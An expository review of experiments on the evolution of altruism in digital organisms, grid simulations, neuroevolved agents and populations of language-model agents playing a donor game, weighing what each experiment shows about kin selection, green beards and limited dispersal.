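Some single-celled organisms kill themselves through internal processes, which biologists call programmed cell death. This may happen because the death helps nearby relatives. The behaviour could also be left over from an earlier environment, a side effect of a useful gene, or a malfunction. In *Suicidal selection*, Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019) used Avida to test whether the benefit to relatives could alone cause this behaviour to evolve. They switched off the logic tasks that normally earn programs extra speed, so programs could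 gain speed only through a relative's death.

The researchers added a self-destruct instruction to the set of instructions that copying errors can introduce. The instruction has a 5 per cent chance of working each time a program runs it. If it works, the program dies and the software checks every neighbour within two cells, up to 24 programs. A neighbour counts as kin if its genome differs from the dead program's at no more than three of the 100 positions.

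The instruction had two versions. The helping version multiplied the metabolic rate of kin by 5, and the harming version divided that of non-kin by 5. The change took effect in the neighbours' offspring.

A program that runs the instruction once still has a 95 per cent chance of surviving, so it can pass the instruction on.

Vostinar and colleagues ran 30 populations of each kind for 60,000 updates (Avida's unit of time), or about 2,000 generations. In control populations the instruction still killed the program but had no effect on its neighbours.

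| Effect of a successful self-destruction | Programs that ran the instruction | Same instruction with no effect on neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Kin's offspring run 5 times faster | 12.52% | 0.09% |
| Non-kin's offspring run 5 times slower | 7.11% | 0.09% |

These percentages count programs that tried to self-destruct, and most attempts fail. If each program in the helping version tried only once, about one in 160 would have died this way. In its comparison of definitions of kin, the article also gives a lower figure of 10.32 per cent for the same setting, but both figures are more than a hundred times the control rate.

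In the control, selection still acts against self-destruction because a program that destroys itself makes no more copies, so survival is not random. But mutation introduced the instruction at the same rate in both treatments, which differed only in how self-destruction affected neighbours. Mutation bias therefore cannot explain why one population used the instruction so much more than the other.

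Self-deletion is a clearer case of altruism than the restraint that evolved in Goldsby and colleagues' groups. That restraint may have benefited the restrained programs themselves over several tournaments, but a program that has deleted itself cannot share in the benefit or get anything back later.

The helping version was used more on average, but in some conditions a few populations never evolved it, while the harming version was always used to some extent. For biology, the experiment shows that benefits to kin can produce programmed cell death, but not that they did so in any particular species. *The concepts and origins of cell mortality* describes programmed cell death as an adaptation in some lineages and a side effect of starvation or other stress in others.

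### How strict kin recognition should be

The programs in this experiment could not detect whether a neighbour carried the self-destruct instruction, so the software compared whole genomes and treated similarity as a sign that the neighbour probably carried it too. Vostinar and colleagues varied the number of differences allowed between kin from 0, where only exact copies counted as kin, to 100, where all programs counted.

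| Differences allowed | Kin helped per death, early on | Use of the helping version | Non-kin harmed per death, early on | Use of the harming version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.32 | 7.58% | 14.23 | 7.33% |
| 3 | 19.67 | 10.32% | 0.27 | 7.11% |
| 100 | All neighbours | 0.05% | 0 | 0.09% |

(The early counts come from update 500, or roughly generation 17.)

At the loosest setting, both versions failed. The harming version had no programs to harm, so a program that used it died without any benefit. The helping version helped too many neighbours that lacked the instruction. By update 2,000, each death was helping about 18 programs without the instruction, compared with about 5 when only three differences were allowed. Those 18 gained the extra speed without risking death.

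Self-destruction spread only when it benefited relatives and not the unrelated programs next to them. Taylor's model of viscous populations predicts that indiscriminate help would fail here, because an Avida grid is usually full and daughters are born next to their parents.

Self-destruction persisted under the strictest setting, but the helping version was used less because each death benefited fewer programs. A daughter with a single harmless mutation no longer counted as kin, even if it had inherited the instruction. The setting also held back useful mutations, since any new variant was at a disadvantage next to exact copies of the older type. The population therefore stayed nearly uniform, which left little variation for selection to act on.

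Strictness made less difference to the harming version. Vostinar and colleagues conclude that this version was used most under the most extreme discrimination, but the difference between 7.33 and 7.11 per cent was not statistically significant. Use was clearly lower only at a setting of 10 differences, where it was 4.67 per cent. The best setting probably also depends on the mutation rate, because relatives differ more when copying is less accurate.

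### Helping relatives by harming strangers

In the harming version, relatives benefit only indirectly, because their competitors slow down and leave them more of the nearby cells to fill. Similarly, in some strains of *E. coli*, a bacterium bursts and releases a toxin that kills its neighbours, except for relatives that are resistant to it.

In Hamilton's classification, a program's self-destruction is spite towards the strangers it harms and altruism towards the relatives it benefits. Hamilton's rule can cover both, because relatedness can be negative when it is measured relative to local competitors. If half of a program's neighbours carry the self-destruct instruction, a neighbour that certainly lacks it has a relatedness of (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1. The benefit *b* to this neighbour is also negative, because it is harmed, so *rb* is positive and counts in favour of the act.

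Selection for helping relatives and selection for harming strangers therefore work in much the same way. With both versions of the instruction, the offspring of nearby kin run five times as fast as the offspring of non-kin. The helping version also gives these kin an advantage over programs further away, which may be one reason it was used more. Another reason is that harm is useful only when non-kin are within reach.

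Johnson, Strauss and colleagues (2014), in *More Bang For Your Buck*, studied a more violent version, in which an exploding program killed every unrelated program within two cells. They describe an earlier Avida experiment by Goings and colleagues (2004) in which such explosions were most likely to evolve when offspring stayed near their parents. In a well-mixed population, an exploding program's relatives were scattered and rarely close enough to benefit.

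Johnson and colleagues tested whether programs would evolve to explode at the right moment. They made two instructions available through mutation. One checked whether the share of surrounding cells occupied by relatives was below a threshold set by the program itself. The other gave the program a 5 per cent chance of exploding, but only if the check was positive. Both evolved, and by the end a typical program ran the exploding instruction twice and the sensing instruction once, compared with 0.04 times for an instruction that did nothing.

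The threshold settled at about 92 per cent, so programs surrounded almost entirely by relatives did not explode. An explosion there would have killed no competitors. Programs that could sense their relatives exploded less than half as often as those that could not, and killed 2.0 competitors per explosion instead of 1.2.

Sensing takes processor time, so the researchers also had the two types compete directly, using hand-written programs whose strategies could not mutate. The sensing type took over in all 30 runs when it started with half the population, and in every run when it started with 95 per cent. But when it started with 5 per cent, it died out in all 30 runs, even though it used its explosions better. This is probably because each type's explosions kill the other, so a rare type suffers far more explosions than it causes. Self-sacrifice that works by killing members of other lineages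 can therefore protect an established lineage against a better one.

### Help aimed at kin or at similar programs

In the self-destruct experiments, the researchers decided which programs counted as kin. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) instead gave Avida programs several methods for targeting help, and natural selection determined which methods spread.

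Programs in this experiment helped by donating energy, which was less drastic than dying. Each program started with 100 units of energy, which determined how fast it ran. It could donate up to 100 times, and each donation took 5 units from the donor and gave a neighbour 50. Clune and colleagues found similar results with other values as long as the recipient gained at least about three times what the donor lost. Each experiment consisted of 50 runs on a grid of 3,600 cells, starting with programs that did nothing but copy themselves.

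They compared each kind of donation with an instruction that did nothing, which shows how often programs run an instruction that selection neither favours nor opposes. They also included donations to a random neighbour.

| Ways of choosing a recipient | What programs mostly used by the end |
|---|---|
| Parent or offspring | Parent or offspring, with nearly 100 donations per program |
| Parent or offspring, or a genetically similar neighbour | Similar neighbour, with about 90 donations, against fewer than 10 to kin |
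| The same, plus a green beard that required 1 donation | Similar neighbour |
| The same, but with a green beard that required 100 donations | Green beard |
| The same, but with a marker that showed the exact number of donations | Marker showing the exact number |

When programs could donate only to random neighbours, they donated less often than they ran the instruction that did nothing. Selection therefore opposed indiscriminate help, even though programs lived near their relatives. Vostinar and colleagues later found the same result when every neighbour counted as kin.

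Similarity displaced kinship because family ties poorly predicted which programs carried the donation instruction. The programs reproduced sexually. When two were ready to divide, the software swapped a section of their genomes, and the partner could come from anywhere in the population. A program's offspring could therefore inherit the other parent's code in place of the donation instruction.

In the similarity condition, programs donated only to neighbours whose genomes differed from their own by fewer than 15 changes. About 35 per cent of recipients of kin donations fell outside this limit. Donors and recipients differed by an average of 14.4 changes in kin donations and 7.5 in donations to similar programs.

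The researchers chose the limit of 15 so that similarity would be more accurate than kinship, so the experiment shows that selection favours the more accurate method, not that similarity always beats kinship. Similarity did less well against kinship when the researchers lowered the mutation rate. All the programs were then more alike, so a close match was a less reliable sign that a neighbour carried the instruction.

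### Why the green beard failed

A green beard should identify other donors more accurately than kinship or similarity does. In Clune and colleagues' version, a program donated only to neighbours that carried the green-beard instruction and ran it at least once. The software checked this by testing each new program separately before placing it on the grid, so every green-beard donation went to another donor.

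Yet programs hardly used it and kept donating to similar neighbours. Goldsby said this surprised the team, according to MSUToday's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic*.

The problem was that one donation was enough to qualify a program to receive them. Suppose every program makes two green-beard donations, losing 10 units, and receives two, gaining 100. A mutant that makes only one donation still qualifies, so it gains about 100 units but loses only 5. It runs slightly faster than its neighbours, and its descendants take over. Clune and colleagues call such a program a kind of "falsebeard", because it shows the marker but gives less than the others.

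To test this explanation, they changed the number of donations a program had to make before it could receive any. With thresholds of 1, 25, 50 and 100, the average number of donations rose to the threshold each time and hardly went beyond it. When the threshold was 100, the maximum number of donations a program could make, the green beard beat both kinship and similarity.

An experimenter had to choose that threshold, so the researchers then tried a marker that could evolve. A program donated only to neighbours that donated exactly as often as it did, so each level of donation acted as a separate beard colour. A mutant that gave less changed colour and lost the help of its former group. A mutant that gave more also changed colour, and its descendants helped only each other. Donations rose close to the maximum and stayed there for thousands of generations.

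These donors and recipients were not close relatives. Their genomes differed by an average of 53 changes, compared with 14 for donations to kin. The marker also won when the researchers placed offspring at random on the grid. Altruism can therefore evolve without families or neighbourhoods if agents can reliably identify others that are equally altruistic. Relatedness is still high because it concerns only the trait for helping.

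Kinship and similarity do not need a threshold because relatives tend to be about equally generous. If a program mutates to give less, only its close relatives still treat it as kin. Its descendants gain at these relatives' expense and replace them, but can then get help only from each other. They receive less than the more generous families around them, which outcompete them. An increase in generosity is harder to start because a more generous mutant at first gives more than it gets. Its line must survive by chance for a few generations, until its descendants differ enough from the old type to stop helping it.

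Clune and colleagues doubt that a marker that shows exactly how generous an organism is exists in nature, because a single mutation would have to change the marker, the amount of help and the choice of recipients together. The green beards biologists have found involve yes-or-no decisions, so an organism cannot give slightly less.

*Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* (Trubenová and Hager, 2019) describes two green beards in living organisms. Yeast cells with a certain gene grow more slowly but stick together in clumps that protect the cells inside from harmful chemicals. Fire ant workers with a certain set of genes kill queens that lack it, which they recognise by smell. The ants' green beard, like the harming version of the self-destruct instruction, favours its carriers by removing others.

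### How reliable a marker must be

A marker may be useful even if it is an imperfect sign of altruism. Trubenová and Hager calculated how closely the marker and altruism must be linked when groups form at random, which makes relatedness zero in their model. Each agent inherits a marker strength and a tendency towards altruism, and strong markers make groupmates more altruistic.

Let *N* be the size of the group. One unit of altruism costs the actor *c* and gives each groupmate *b*. One extra unit of marker makes each groupmate ψ units more altruistic. If both traits vary equally in the population, the tendency towards altruism increases when

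ρ > *c* / ((*N* − 1)*b*ψ)

where ρ is the correlation between marker and altruism. The term (*N* − 1)*b*ψ is what an extra unit of marker brings its bearer in help from the other *N* − 1 members. Altruism is costly in itself, but it can increase if it is inherited together with a marker that attracts enough help.

In a group of 15 with *b* and *c* both equal to 1, the required correlation is 0.71 if ψ is 0.1, but only 0.07 if ψ is 1. If ψ is 0.05, the required correlation would be 1.43, which is impossible, so altruism cannot increase. Simulations of 50 groups of 15 matched the formula. Each agent treats all its groupmates alike, so altruists do not single each other out. Trubenová and Hager accept that this makes the model less like biologists' original green beard.

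The formula shows whether altruism increases in the next generation, but not whether it will last. Trubenová and Hager let populations evolve for 500 generations and then added one cheater, which had a strong marker and a weak tendency towards altruism. In some runs the cheater's descendants took over. This happened less often in populations with more groups, but the initial correlation between marker and altruism made no visible difference. A correlation that depends only on the population's current makeup does not protect altruism once a mutation breaks it.

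The beard colours in Clune and colleagues' software lasted because no mutation could separate them from altruism. The researchers contrast this with an earlier model by Jansen and van Baalen (2006), in which beard colour and altruism could separate. In that model, cheaters eventually invaded every group of altruists, and altruism survived in the population only because new groups kept forming.

### What the experimenters supplied

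Researchers gave Avida programs the ability to self-destruct. Vostinar and colleagues wrote the instruction, gave it a 5 per cent chance of working, determined its effect on neighbours and made it available through a single mutation. Evolution determined only whether programs used it. Johnson and colleagues' programs evolved somewhat more, since they combined sensing with exploding and set their own threshold. But the researchers had written both instructions, and the exploding instruction by default read the sensing instruction's result from where it was stored.

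This does not weaken the claim that selection can favour self-sacrifice, because the control programs had the same instruction with the same risk of death and hardly used it. It greatly weakens any claim that self-sacrifice would appear by itself in a population of programs. A program would then have to evolve both a way of recognising relatives and a way of benefiting them by its death, and neither is useful without the other. Similarly, André and Nolfi's robots failed to evolve reciprocity because they needed many mutations before any mutation was beneficial.

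The benefit was also very large. Early in the runs with the standard definition of kin, one death made the offspring of about 20 relatives run five times faster. Vostinar and colleagues call this effect extreme and say they wanted to imitate cases such as a bacterium whose death stops a virus from killing its relatives. They compared it only with no effect at all. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large the benefit must be for self-destruction to persist, and unlike the experiment with food-sharing robots, it doesn't test Hamilton's rule quantitatively.

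Perfect recognition may be the most important thing the experimenters supplied. The software read every neighbour's whole genome without error, and a program could not fake its similarity. Programs that had to recognise each other by outward signs would make mistakes and could be deceived. Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004), in *Altruism via kin-selection strategies that rely on arbitrary tags*, studied a harder case, in which agents relied on arbitrary markers that evolved together with their altruism.

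*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that leaves more to evolution. It started with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each, with no built-in way to copy themselves. The software repeatedly joined two programs in a shared memory and ran both. Programs that overwrote their partner with their own code eventually appeared and spread. Every step used energy, and a program with more energy than its partner ran faster. An instruction called STEAL took energy from the partner but wasted a fifth of it.

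The programs evolved to steal very little, even when they were paired at random and could not remember each other. Thieves remained a minority in a test without mutation, so copying errors were not the only reason stealing was rare. Jha and colleagues explain that theft drains the energy a pair needs to run code, so a thief may fail to finish copying itself. Programs that did not steal built up reserves, ran faster and could overwrite a thief before it finished.

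What Jha and colleagues call cooperation is probably not altruism. Stealing gives a program more energy immediately, but programs that steal seem to leave fewer copies, so not stealing benefits the program itself. Partners were random, so relatedness was about zero and selection should have eliminated any real sacrifice. No program gave up its own copies to help another, and even the programs that didn't steal reproduced by overwriting their partners. The experiment shows that self-copying can arise from random code, but the researchers had to supply the STEAL instruction.

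## Simulated worlds where agents live and breed among neighbours

In most of the experiments with robots and Avida programs, researchers arranged for relatives to meet or told the software which agents counted as kin. Relatives can also end up together because offspring start life next to their parents. In Taylor's model that is not enough for altruism to spread, because competition between relatives exactly cancels the benefit of helping them. Researchers have used several simulated worlds to test whether this still holds when agents die at different times and leave gaps. They write the rules of these worlds but don't sort the agents into groups or score them.

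### Helping neighbours on a grid

Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, placed agents on a grid of 50 × 50 sites with joined edges, so that every site has four neighbours. The grid starts empty, and one immigrant with random traits arrives each period. Every agent has a 12 per cent chance of reproducing. This chance falls by 1 percentage point for each neighbour the agent helps and rises by 3 percentage points for each neighbour that helps it. An agent can reproduce only if there is an empty site next to it for the offspring, which inherits its parent's traits with a mutation rate of 0.5 per cent per trait. At the end of the period, each agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying.

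In some versions, agents also inherit one of four colours. One trait determines whether an agent helps neighbours of its own colour, and another whether it helps neighbours of other colours. Hammond and Axelrod call agents that help only their own colour "contingent altruists". Colour and behaviour mutate separately, so an agent that helps nobody can have the same colour as its helpful neighbours, which makes colour a less reliable sign of altruism than a green beard.

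The researchers ran each version ten times for 2,000 periods. Their count of altruists includes both contingent altruists and agents that help everyone.

| Version | Altruists when the cost is a third of the benefit | Altruists when the cost is two-thirds of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Random partners, no colours | 4.6% | – |
| Random partners, colours | 22.0% | – |
| Neighbours, no colours | 74.4% | 13.7% |
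| Neighbours, colours | 89.0% | 68.0% |

If selection had no effect on helping, about half the agents would be altruists in any version, because half the possible strategies are altruistic. With random partners, selection therefore opposed altruism even when agents could see colours. Living among relatives was enough for altruism to dominate, but only when helping took little from the helper.

In the version with both neighbours and colours, 76 per cent of agents were contingent altruists, which helped only their own colour, when helping was only a small burden on the helper. Another 13 per cent helped everyone, 9 per cent helped nobody and 2 per cent helped only other colours. Hammond and Axelrod had not built in any preference for an agent's own colour, so it evolved.

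### What the colours add

A simple case shows why colours matter more when help is expensive. Suppose a region of altruists meets a region of non-altruists along a straight border. Each agent on the border has three neighbours of its own type and one of the other. Their chances of reproducing are:

| | Altruist | Non-altruist |
|---|---|---|
| No colours, cost of 1 point | 17% | 15% |
| No colours, cost of 2 points | 13% | 15% |
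| Regions of different colours, cost of 1 point | 18% | 12% |
| Regions of different colours, cost of 2 points | 15% | 12% |

The type with the higher chance of reproducing tends to fill the sites that open up along the border. Without colours, altruists also help the non-altruists across the border, and at the higher cost of helping they no longer stay ahead. Contingent altruists help only within their own region and stay ahead at either cost.

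A non-altruist of the same colour is a bigger threat. Surrounded by four contingent altruists, it has a 24 per cent chance of reproducing, compared with 20 per cent for an altruist in its place. Its descendants spread at first, but they soon live mostly next to each other and receive little help. Contingent altruists of another colour can then expand into their region. This works only with more than one colour, but two were enough to keep the altruists' share at 86.8 per cent.

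These helpers are altruists by the lifetime definition, because each leaves fewer offspring than a non-altruist would in the same place. Hammond and Axelrod point out that contingent altruists still have more grandchildren on average. Their offspring grow up among helpers, while a non-altruist's offspring grow up among other non-altruists.

Colours also made altruism less sensitive to other conditions. When the researchers replaced half of the local interactions with random ones, altruists fell to 43.9 per cent without colours but only to 78.4 per cent with them. Colours raised the highest cost at which altruists could make up at least half the population from 47 to 78 per cent of the benefit. Agents that misjudged colours a tenth of the time did almost as well as those that never misjudged them. Altruists also took over a grid that started full of non-altruists and received no immigrants,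 reaching 90.7 per cent.

### Room to expand

Without colours, altruists on this grid did well with a benefit only three times the cost. On a fixed network with four neighbours per agent, Ohtsuki and colleagues' death–birth rule requires a benefit more than four times the cost. One likely reason is that their network is always full, whereas Hammond and Axelrod's grid has empty places.

In their model, the gaps favour altruists. A non-altruist among its own kind has a 12 per cent chance of reproducing and a 10 per cent chance of dying. To replace itself, it needs an empty site next to it in more than four periods out of five, so regions of non-altruists remain sparse. An altruist with four altruistic neighbours has a 20 per cent chance of reproducing and needs an empty site only about half the time. Altruists can therefore fill their region more densely, and their extra offspring don't all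 displace relatives.

Mitteldorf and Wilson made empty space a central part of their model in *Population Viscosity and the Evolution of Altruism* (2000). The NetLogo Models Library's *Altruism*, a teaching model based on their paper, shows how it works. Each site on a grid holds an altruist, a selfish agent or nothing. An altruist has a fitness of

1 − *c* + *b* × (altruists in its neighbourhood)/5

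and a selfish agent has the same fitness without the cost *c*. A neighbourhood is a site and the four sites next to it. An altruist therefore gets back a fifth of its own gift, so helping is altruism only while *b* is less than 5*c*. With the library's example values of *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, the altruist still loses 0.1 by helping.

A lottery decides what occupies each site in the next step, with the five sites in its neighbourhood weighted by their fitness. If there are no empty sites, selfish agents drive altruists to extinction. In the library's example, a neighbourhood has three altruists with a total weight of 3.2 and two selfish agents with a total weight of 2.6. The altruists hold 60 per cent of the sites but have only a 55.2 per cent chance of winning the central one.

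The model also has a "harshness" setting, which gives empty sites a weight of their own, and a "disease" setting, which makes occupied sites more likely to become empty. When these settings are high enough, altruists can survive and even dominate, because both types then compete against empty space.

Suppose an empty site has a weight of 0.96, and a neighbourhood contains three empty sites and two agents of the same type. Two altruists that each have three altruistic neighbours have a fitness of 1.2 each, and together they have a 45 per cent chance of filling the central site. Two selfish agents without altruistic neighbours have a fitness of 1 each and a 41 per cent chance. Selfish agents still do better wherever the two types mix, but groups of altruists spread faster into empty space.

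Mitteldorf and Wilson's paper has three versions of this idea, according to Evolved Cooperation's *Spatial Altruism*, an independent re-implementation. In one, empty sites compete continuously. In the other two, a periodic disaster either kills agents scattered across the whole grid or clears a compact area. In some of the re-implementation's tests, disasters removed half the population at intervals of 50. When the deaths were scattered, altruists and selfish agents always coexisted at some costs and benefits. Clearing compact areas allowed coexistence over a narrower range. Evolved Cooperation suggests this is because few agents are left in a position to recolonise a cleared area. Empty space may therefore help altruists less if it comes in large blocks.

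Kanwal and Gardner avoided Taylor's cancellation in a similar way, by letting extra offspring leave crowded patches. In 2008 Grafen and Archetti explained why, in populations of constant size, altruism evolves more easily if generations overlap, if help increases the number of offspring rather than survival, and if neighbours compete for a place only after a death has opened it. Hammond and Axelrod's grid has all three features, although its population size can change.

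Agents on both grids either helped or didn't. In *The spatial spread of altruism versus the evolutionary response of egoists* (Koella, 2000), each individual could vary how much it invested in helping its neighbours, and altruism again spread when individuals interacted and dispersed only over short distances.

### Restraint over shared food

Agents can also help their neighbours by leaving them food. Justin Werfel and Yaneer Bar-Yam modelled this with individuals that could reproduce less often when resources were scarce. The New England Complex Systems Institute's *Spatial predator-prey models and the evolution of altruism* treats such restraint as altruistic because selfish individuals that eat and breed as fast as possible should have an immediate advantage.

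The New England Complex Systems Institute's *The evolution of reproductive restraint through social communication* describes a model in which communication between individuals affected their reproduction. It reports that selfish individuals added to an altruistic population always died out. The institute links this to the danger of overexploiting resources. A fast breeder's descendants inherit the area it has depleted, so its early advantage can lead to the extinction of its line.

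Selfish agents can also destroy the neighbours that support them. *Evolution as a result of resource flow in ecosystems* (2023) describes a simulation in which defectors exploit cooperators. When agents moved little, many defectors died young because they had driven nearby cooperators to extinction. Mobile defectors could find new cooperators to exploit.

Whether restraint is altruism depends on who suffers when the resources run out. If an agent that takes too much soon starves, restraint may increase its own lifetime reproduction, so it isn't altruism. If the shortage comes only after the agent has died, restraint leaves it with fewer offspring and benefits its neighbours and later generations. A lineage's eventual extinction therefore doesn't show whether its selfish members did well in their own lifetimes.

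### Feeding the young in a world without scores

The agents on Hammond and Axelrod's grid inherited simple instructions to help or not. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) studied agents that had to choose individual movements to find food, reproduce and help. Each run started with 2,000 agents, each with a random neural network, on a grid of 100 × 100 tiles, and the population could grow to 2,500. At each step, every empty tile had a 0.3 per cent chance of growing a plant. The researchers never reset the world or the population during a run and gave the agents no fitness score. Agents survived and reproduced as long as they had enough energy.

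| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| Being newborn | Starts with 65 |
| Each time step | Loses 0.1 |
| Any action other than staying idle | Loses another 1 |
| Eating a plant | Gains 20, up to a maximum of 200 |
| Producing an offspring | Parent needs at least 85 and loses 30 |
| Feeding another agent | Feeder loses 20, recipient gains 20 |

An agent dies when its energy falls below zero, and it can't reproduce during its first 100 steps. An infant that acts at every step uses 1.1 units of energy per step, so without food it dies after about 60 steps. One feeding keeps it alive for about 18 more. The parent uses 21 units on that feeding, including the action itself, which is 70 per cent of the energy needed to produce another offspring.

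Each agent could see plants and other agents in the 11 × 11 square of tiles around it. It could also tell which agents were infants and which were its own offspring. An agent could feed another only by standing next to it and facing it. The agents had no memory and learned nothing during their lives, so their behaviour changed only through small random changes to the networks that offspring inherited.

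Taylor-Davies and colleagues expected parents to feed their offspring more when infants needed the food more. To make infancy harder, they either reduced the energy infants got from plants, made infants' attempts to eat fail more often, or made their movements fail more often. Adults were unaffected. In a control where parents could not feed their offspring, fewer infants generally survived in the harsher settings, though the trends were uneven. They then allowed feeding and ran 20 populations per setting for 500,000 steps each.

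They estimated the benefit of feeding from how much longer fed infants lived than unfed ones. Across all runs, a benefit 10 percentage points larger was associated with about 24 per cent more feeding, assuming they used natural logarithms. Differences in benefit accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding.

The researchers measured how selectively agents fed their own offspring by taking the share of feedings that went to offspring and subtracting the share expected from how often agents faced them. Selectivity also rose with the benefit, though the benefit accounted for only 12 per cent of its variation. Selectivity and the amount of feeding were much more closely linked, with each accounting for 71 per cent of the variation in the other, so in most runs with a lot of feeding, agents favoured their own offspring.

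The estimated benefit is a weak measure because infants that live longer for other reasons also have more chances to be fed, so some of the difference in lifespan could appear even if feeding had no effect. Comparing the amount of feeding directly with the hardship settings would avoid this problem.

The study is also a loose test of Hamilton's rule. Taylor-Davies and colleagues put the relatedness between parent and offspring at almost 1, since each copy differs from its parent only by small random changes. But relatedness also depends on how similar the rest of the population is, which they did not measure. They acknowledge that a full quantitative test would need a continuous measure of relatedness. Their results support the prediction that agents help their offspring more when the offspring benefit more from it, but don't establish the threshold at which feeding starts to spread.

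### Is feeding one's own young altruism?

Taylor-Davies and colleagues call this feeding altruistic because it does not help the parent to survive or reproduce. Whether they are right depends on when an offspring counts towards the parent's fitness. Suppose a parent has 60 units of energy to spare. It could use them all to produce two offspring, each with a 30 per cent chance of growing up. Or it could use 51 units to produce one offspring and feed it once, giving it a 70 per cent chance.

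Feeding is altruism if offspring are counted at birth, because the parent that feeds leaves one copy of itself instead of two. But an average of 0.7 of its offspring survive to adulthood, compared with 0.6 for a parent that doesn't feed, so by that count feeding is simply an efficient way to reproduce.

Counting offspring at adulthood makes more sense here, because an infant that starves cannot reproduce. The parent already spends 30 units to produce each offspring, which is not considered altruism, and later feeding adds to the same investment. Biologists usually treat such parental care as part of the parent's own reproduction. Feeding another agent's infant would be a clearer sacrifice, but where feeding was common, it went disproportionately to the feeders' own offspring. The experiment is good evidence that parental care can evolve without a fitness score, but much weaker evidence for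 altruism than programs that destroy themselves to help other programs' offspring.

### Is living near relatives enough?

When Hammond and Axelrod removed locality from their model, they changed both where offspring were born and whom agents met. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) separated these two changes in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*. Their agents still interacted with their four neighbours, but in some runs offspring appeared at random sites. They tested six ratios of benefit to cost between 1.5 and 4, with 30 runs for each version and ratio.

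When agents were born in random places, helping did not become common, whether or not they could see colours. Altruism therefore spread only if neighbours tended to be relatives, and meeting the same neighbours repeatedly was not enough.

When offspring were born near their parents, helping at first became equally common with and without colours. The rates of helping diverged after about 300 periods, when the grid had filled up and groups of altruists ran into groups of non-altruists. Without colours, helping then declined unless its cost was very low relative to its benefit. When the benefit was twice the cost, the rates ended up more than 40 percentage points apart. When it was four times the cost, helping did not decline without colours, and the gap was less than 10 points. Kaznatcheev and Shultz conclude that cooperation arises from local birth and is then maintained by colours.

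Taylor-Davies and colleagues made similar changes to their feeding experiment. In one set of runs they hid which infants were an agent's own offspring, and in another they placed newborns at random. Both changes weakened the links between the benefit of feeding and how much and how selectively agents fed infants. Random birthplaces had the larger effect, so the researchers concluded that limited dispersal mattered more than recognition.

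That comparison is uneven, however, because placing newborns at random limits a parent far more than hiding the offspring marker does. A parent can see only 121 of the 10,000 tiles, so a newborn placed at random has about a 1.2 per cent chance of appearing within its view. The parent must then reach the infant before feeding it, so recognising its offspring is of little use. When the marker was hidden, newborns still appeared next to their parents, and parents could still see that they were infants. An agent that fed any infant directly in front of it would often have fed its own. The experiment shows that parents and offspring must be able to meet, but it doesn't measure how useful recognition is once they do.

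Recognition alone can be enough for selection to favour altruism if it is as accurate as the marker of an agent's exact level of generosity in Clune and colleagues' Avida experiment. Hammond and Axelrod's colours were less accurate, so they were useful only where agents were born near their parents, which made neighbours of the same colour likely to be relatives.

Living near relatives isn't always enough for altruism to evolve. Programs on Avida's crowded grids did not evolve to help random neighbours. On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, where offspring could fill empty spaces, helping spread even when agents could not tell each other apart, provided it only slightly reduced the helper's chance of reproducing. When that reduction was doubled, altruists remained common only if they could also distinguish other agents by colour.

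## Selection in populations of language-model agents

On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, helping could spread only through selection, chance or random mutation, because agents could not think about their inherited instructions or reword them for their offspring. Language-model agents have habits from training and can work out what a game rewards. In some experiments, a model also rewrites the agents' instructions before passing them on. Each of these can make a population more or less helpful without selection.

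### What a language-model agent inherits

The experimenters do not retrain the models between generations. New agents inherit something simpler:

| What a new agent inherits | How it can come to differ from its parents |
|---|---|
| A system prompt, the text that tells a model its role before it gets a task | A model rewrites the parent's text |
| A strategy in words | The new agent reads the strategies of several successful agents and writes its own |
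| A choice of model and attitude, such as "selfish" | Rare random changes replace the model or the attitude |

Agents inherit a choice of model and attitude most faithfully, because it is copied without rewording. Inheriting this choice also lets selection act on the models themselves, because rival agents may run different ones.

A strategy written in words is harder to trace. If a new agent reads the advice of six survivors and writes its own version, it has six parents, and researchers cannot count how many copies each parent left. They can still check whether the survivors were more generous than the agents that did not survive.

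### What can look like selection

A model may have learned to cooperate in well-known games during training. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, warn that tests with visible rewards may bring out behaviour that models remember from training rather than work out by reasoning. Such agents cooperate from the first generation, so a high level of cooperation is not evidence of selection. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, found that some models sacrificed their own interests for the collective good while others defaulted to self-interest, but their 225 agents did not reproduce or inherit anything.

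Reasoning can also change agents' behaviour. An agent that knows the rules, and knows that only the best performers survive, may conclude that generosity will help it survive. In the simulation by Gupta and colleagues, language-model agents read about their peers' results and changed their own behaviour without copying anyone's strategy. Cooperation could spread through such a group even if no agent died or reproduced.

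The third possibility is mutation bias, which can make a population more generous without selection. Suppose that a random half of the agents survive each generation and a model writes new strategies to replace the rest. If each new strategy is 4 percentage points more generous than the survivors' average, the population becomes 2 points more generous per generation on average. Over ten generations, with nine rounds of replacement, the increase is 18 points.

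A neutral control can reveal bias introduced by the rewriting. The experimenter keeps the rewriting but picks survivors at random, then measures how much the trait still changes. Everything the agents read should stay the same. If new agents are normally told that their advice comes from the best performers, they should also be told this in the control, because the wording itself may influence what they write.

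### A donor game over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment on selection among language-model agents, in which populations of 12 played a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents were paired at random, and one agent in each pair could give any share of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. The agents would finish with 30,720 units on average if everyone always gave everything, and with 10 if nobody gave.

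No two agents met twice, so a recipient could not repay its donor. But each donor saw how much its recipient had given in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. A generous agent could therefore gain a reputation and receive more from others, a mechanism biologists call indirect reciprocity.

After each generation, Vallinder and Hughes kept the six richest agents and added six new ones. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies and scores, then modified those strategies to create its own. Each run lasted ten generations and used the same model for every agent. There were five runs for each of three models, all of which have since been superseded.

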